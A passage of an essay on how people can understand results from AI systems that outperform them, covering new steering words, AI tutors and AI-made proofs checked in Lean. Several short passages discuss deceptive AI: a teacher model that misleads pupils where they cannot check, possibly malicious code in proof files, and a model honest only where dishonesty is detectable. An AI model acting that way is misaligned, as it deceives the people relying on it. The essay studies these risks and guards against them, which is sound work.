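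Most of these words stand for ideas that people already have, so a plain instruction might work as well. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with instructions on a different model, Mistral 7B. On the same scale, a new word for short answers scored 95.5% and an ordinary instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the new word scored 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. When they used both new words in one prompt, the score for child-friendliness fell to 23.4%. This weakens the argument that new words are valuable because people can combine them, though Hewitt and colleagues had more success with words that they trained together.

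New words would be most useful for ideas that nobody can put into an instruction. The closest example so far is a word that Hewitt and colleagues trained to make one model, Gemma, produce answers that are more probable under a stronger model, Gemini, than an ordinary answer is. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when it was given five examples instead. But this shows only that Gemma learned the word, and a person could use it without knowing why Gemini gives those answers a higher probability.

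Later work has mainly used new words to control or extend models, rather than to teach people machine concepts. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a new word from definitions alone. When prompts used a word trained this way for hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, the model hallucinated more if asked to and less if asked not to. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) uses new words to add skills to a model without changing its weights, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses them during training to influence which traits a model picks up.

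### A model that teaches

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's continuations, but they couldn't ask why their own move was worse. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try moves and see how AlphaZero replies. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should do the teaching. In agentic interpretability, the model works out during a conversation what the person knows and where they are confused, and uses this to help them understand the model.

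In their hypothetical chess example, a tutor that combined a language model with AlphaZero's skill might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring. It could introduce a new idea under a made-up name such as "super_chess_37", design puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone, and answer questions about them. The tutor and player could then clear up misunderstandings, which was not possible in the grandmaster study.

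Kim and colleagues admit that a conversation covers only what the person and the model happen to bring up, so it can miss important behaviour that a systematic search of the model's circuits might find. Conversations are also hard to evaluate. The pupil's replies shape the lesson, so no two lessons are alike, and researchers can't easily repeat one or find out which part helped. Kim and colleagues suggest using other language models as stand-in pupils for some tests, but still consider it essential to measure whether people get better at a real task.

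The method also relies on the teacher's honesty. A deceptive model would know what its pupil already believed and what the pupil could check, so Kim and colleagues think direct inspection may suit safety-critical work better. They also propose combining the two, with researchers changing a model's activations while it explains what is happening. A dishonest model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence the researchers could see.

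An honest teacher can also be wrong, as Claude was about how it adds numbers. But a chess tutor only has to be right about chess, and its pupils can test whether it is by playing the moves it recommends, even if its explanation of how it found them is false.

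## AI-made proofs: checking a result and understanding it

Mathematicians can verify a proof by checking each step, no matter who or what wrote it, whereas chess players can test a tutor's advice only by playing more games. In 2026 AI models settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which makes the subject a good test of whether people can follow a system that outperforms them.

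People can confirm that a result is right without understanding why, and they can understand why without knowing how the AI found it. Until recently, these kinds of knowledge usually came together. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) point out in *After Math* that nobody could write a hugely complicated valid proof without already having some idea of why the theorem was true. People can now get such a proof from an AI model without having that idea themselves.

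### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map is invertible if the output always determines the input. Some maps are invertible near every point but not overall, like one that takes each spot on a spiral car park ramp to the point on the ground directly below it. Spots within a short stretch of the ramp all have different points below them, but spots on different floors can share one.

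The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around a point. If the determinant isn't zero, the map doesn't flatten the region, and nearby inputs have different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is invertible.

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that this is false, in the casual message that Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes in its title. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. It turns x, y and z into three new numbers:

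p = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

r = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can put in these values:

| x | y | z | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3/2 | 13/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3/2 | 13/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, for example, r is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Three different inputs have the same output, so the map isn't invertible. The remaining step is to show that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which a patient student can do by hand or a computer can do in a moment. Ramos and colleagues also verified the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions. The two-dimensional case was still open in July.

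### Tao's explanation

The check gives no hint of why such a map exists. The mathematician Terence Tao took up that question a day after the announcement, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's New. The determinant of a map like this could have up to 1,330 terms, and all of them except the constant have to cancel out. Three polynomials of this degree have only 360 coefficients between them, so nobody would expect to find such a map by brute force. (Tao's post gives 1,299 conditions where the sum comes to 1,329, and counts the 120 coefficients of a single polynomial.)

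Others had already explained the example geometrically. Tao rewrote the explanation for himself with less specialised algebra and as few unexplained coincidences as he could manage. It starts from the fact that a linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic, and that the same cubic can come from different pairs:

(t − 1)(t² − 5t + 6) = (t − 2)(t² − 4t + 3) = (t − 3)(t² − 3t + 2)

Three pairs of factors give the same product, so someone who sees only the product can't tell which pair it came from. But someone who already knows that the linear factor is close to t − 1 can tell, as long as the two factors have no root in common. Multiplying polynomials, like the ramp, can therefore be reversed locally but not globally.

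The two factors have five coefficients, and the map needs three inputs. Tao removes two with a pair of conditions. If the linear factor has coefficients a and b, and the quadratic has c, d and e, they are:

a²e − abd + b²c = 1

ad + bc = 1

The first keeps the factors from sharing a root, and the second fixes one coefficient of the cubic. The remaining step is to describe every solution by three freely chosen numbers, using only polynomials. These equations allow that, though equations like them seem very unlikely to. If a isn't zero, then a, b and c determine d and e. If a is zero, the equations reduce to b²c = 1 and bc = 1. Two equations of this kind could have six solutions, but these have only one, b = c = 1. Tao then joins the two cases with an explicit formula and, after simple changes of variable, arrives at Fable's map.

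Tao could have chosen the second condition in three essentially different ways, and only one of them works. He checked that one by calculation but wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen used a different approach to explain which terms appear in the map, but they did not explain the coefficients, which Tao's derivation does produce.

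So mathematicians understood most of this result within a day or so. Tao also discussed the problem with an AI chatbot as he worked, and used it to confirm some of his calculations.

### A proof that specialists could not read

Few results come with a check as short as the Jacobian one. The Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about a kind of puzzle. In one version, everyone at a conference must wear a coloured badge, and each pair of colleagues has a rule by which either one's colour determines the other's. It is easy to find out whether people can obey all the rules, by choosing a colour for one person, following the rules from there, and trying the next colour if they clash. Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard once people have to break a few rules. According to the conjecture, with enough colours, even telling a puzzle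 where they can obey 99% of the rules from one where they can obey only 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The conjecture matters because it would limit how closely some problems can be approximated. For example, a standard method splits a network into two groups so that the number of links between them is at least about 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

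*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI published 372 results on 6 October 2026. One of them was a proof that has a version in Lean, a programming language for writing out every definition and step of an argument so that a small program, the kernel, can check that each step follows. The result was therefore certain before anybody understood it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote that people seemed to have understood almost none of the 372 proofs.

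His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The proof depends on a completely new code, a way of writing information with built-in redundancy, which she called "some alien craziness". Yet on the first evening she could say that it was recursive and came with a noise test. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what a central part of the construction achieves, its answer combined claims scattered through the paper. This looks like a machine concept that people had no word for, and it gives no reason to think that people could never grasp it.

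Twelve days after the release, Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, still described most of the papers as hard to read, even for experts. But when his co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better account of the Unique Games proof, he got one. Some of the difficulty came from bad writing, which is much easier to overcome than an idea people can't understand. Gasarch expects that people will eventually produce enlightening versions, but that this will take time.

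### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, describes how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln x for every whole number from 2 to a million gives an estimate of about 78,630 primes, and the actual count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in the estimate for primes up to x never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

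On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof that he had made with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, it has no accompanying paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at 100 pages a day would take nearly seven years.

Confirming it took a day. Eight days earlier the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask of any AI-made Lean proof:

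- Does the formal statement match what people mean?
- Does the code run through without errors?
- Does it prove that statement, and not one with a quietly altered definition?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four questions in the proof's favour. Experts had vetted the formal statement long before, since it was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026) reports that one checker took 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

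Claude wrote the proof checker con-leche, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), so the model helped to check its own work. This is less worrying because con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and checkers that other people wrote in other programming languages agreed with it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1. He adds that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

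The length of the code doesn't show how long a good explanation needs to be. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 129 pages, as SiliconANGLE points out, but the Lean version Anthropic produced with Claude has 13 million lines. Wiles could cite earlier theorems and skip steps that any specialist would fill in. The Riemann proof may shrink similarly once people find its main ideas, although a written version of 250,000 pages is a much worse starting point than Wiles's 129.

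A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying prose is right. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't match the written proof. Someone who studies the written version may be learning an argument that no program has checked. Readable proofs by people can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

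### How far the digestion has got

On the same day, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. A proof about the Euler equations, a simpler model of fluids, was already readable. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations had a broadly clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof was the least digested. A very early look suggested that it uses much of modern number theory. Tao expected digesting it to take some time, and Aaronson expects it to take years. Five days after the announcement, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that nobody had a complete human explanation.

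Tao considers it an advantage that people can ask Alpöge about the proof. In September, Tao (2026) wrote that a human co-author, Tristan Buckmaster, had explained the key ideas of an earlier AI-assisted proof to him over the phone, which he found a refreshing change from communicating with AI.

Mathematicians have got further in understanding older AI results. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. Aaronson writes in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that others built a counterexample to a different conjecture, directly inspired by the model's. People have to understand an idea to reuse it on a new problem, so this is better evidence of learning from a machine than the grandmasters'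 puzzle scores. In August Claude produced a partial result on the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians worked through it to see how it related to earlier research. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed a new idea and that the result seemed to provide one.

De Toffoli and Duede argue that a problem isn't really solved until people have a proof they can understand and use. This is partly a dispute about the word "solved", since they accept that a Lean proof makes a result certain. But their argument also matters in practice. Tao (2026) had warned that an AI-made solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. A solution would have little direct use in physics, and much of the problem's value lies in what people would learn by solving it.

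Even if people can understand every result, they can also fall further and further behind if AI produces results faster than they can digest them. If fifty teams each needed two months to digest one result, they would need about 15 months for the 372 that OpenAI released in one day.

### How the AI found it

People know much less about how models arrive at their proofs. When OpenAI published ten proofs in August, it added a document in which the model reconstructs how it found each one. Willison (2026) notes that the reasoning behind this account is unpublished, so outsiders can't check the account against it, and models' accounts of their own workings are often inaccurate. According to 虎嗅网, Alpöge said that he pointed out the direction for the Riemann proof and Claude proposed the key chain of steps. His description doesn't explain how Claude came up with those steps.

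This hardly matters for the mathematics. Tao's explanation is just as good even if Fable's reasoning never involved multiplying polynomials. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan said a goddess showed him formulas in dreams, and other mathematicians proved many of them without settling where they came from. Knowing how a model finds its proofs would matter more to someone trying to learn its methods or predict which problems it will fail on.

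### Physics has no kernel

A physicist can check a calculation, but no program can certify that a theory describes the world correctly. The physicist Mario Krenn fears solutions that work but that no physicist understands, and there are already early cases. Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* reports that an AI model found a better design for a gravitational-wave detector, and that nobody understands why it works.

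In *The Legibility Problem* (Asimov Press, 2026), computational biologist Matthew Carter describes a wider version of this fear. He defines the legibility problem as the risk that scientific knowledge from AI becomes incompatible with human understanding. He separates it from interpretability because researchers might fully understand a model's circuits and still not understand its theory of cancer. The theory might use concepts that match none of ours, and groups of AI scientists might develop their own conventions for writing to one another. Carter worries most that useful discoveries would go unused because no human institution could process all the output. Like Krenn, he proposes more tools, including AI systems that explain findings instead of making them, as a "translation layer" between human and AI science.

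Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin, although nobody fully understands how it works. Doctors prescribe it because trials showed that it is effective. Metformin is one of Carter's own examples, but it counts against his claim that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". Trials could also justify using a detector that nobody understands. But a trial tests a drug only in the kinds of patients who take part, and if we don't know how the drug works, it is hard to say who else it will help or harm.

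The remedy that Krenn and Carter propose has had some success in calculations. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. Astra seemed to have solved nearly 90% of them. When the organisers showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it pointed out subtle mistakes in those solutions, and its score rose to 49 out of 50. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty answers, now has Astra check one of his old papers a day. The physicists could follow the corrections because these were well-defined calculations of a kind they did themselves. New concepts are a harder test, and the best evidence that people can learn them from an AI still comes from mathematics, where people know that a result is true before they try to explain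 it.

### Messages that need no trust

Even if Fable had wanted to mislead people about the Jacobian conjecture, the three inputs in the table would still have the same output. For the Riemann proof, the Lean communities took the precaution of checking an inert export, which malicious code hidden in the original files could not have affected. If people can check a message this thoroughly, they don't need to know anything about its sender's aims or workings.

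Most of what people would want to ask an advanced AI can't be checked the way a proof can. Suppose a woman asks whether she should have an operation. Her doctor can look up the studies that the AI cites and recalculate the risks, but neither of them can check in the same way whether it weighed her worries correctly or left out anything important. If she has the operation, she will never find out how she would have done without it. Lean would be no help, because somebody would first have to write "this is good advice for her" as a formal statement. Buzzard's first question was easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis only because mathematicians had agreed for over a century on how to state the hypothesis.

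A model's statement about its own aims is even harder to check. A model that aims to help people and one that aims only to convince them that it does could both write "I want to help".

A long record of correct proofs shows that a model is very good at mathematics, but not that its advice is honest. A checker would have caught a bad proof, so the model had little to gain from offering one. There is often no such check on advice, and a model that was honest only where people could detect dishonesty would have the same record in mathematics as one that was honest everywhere.
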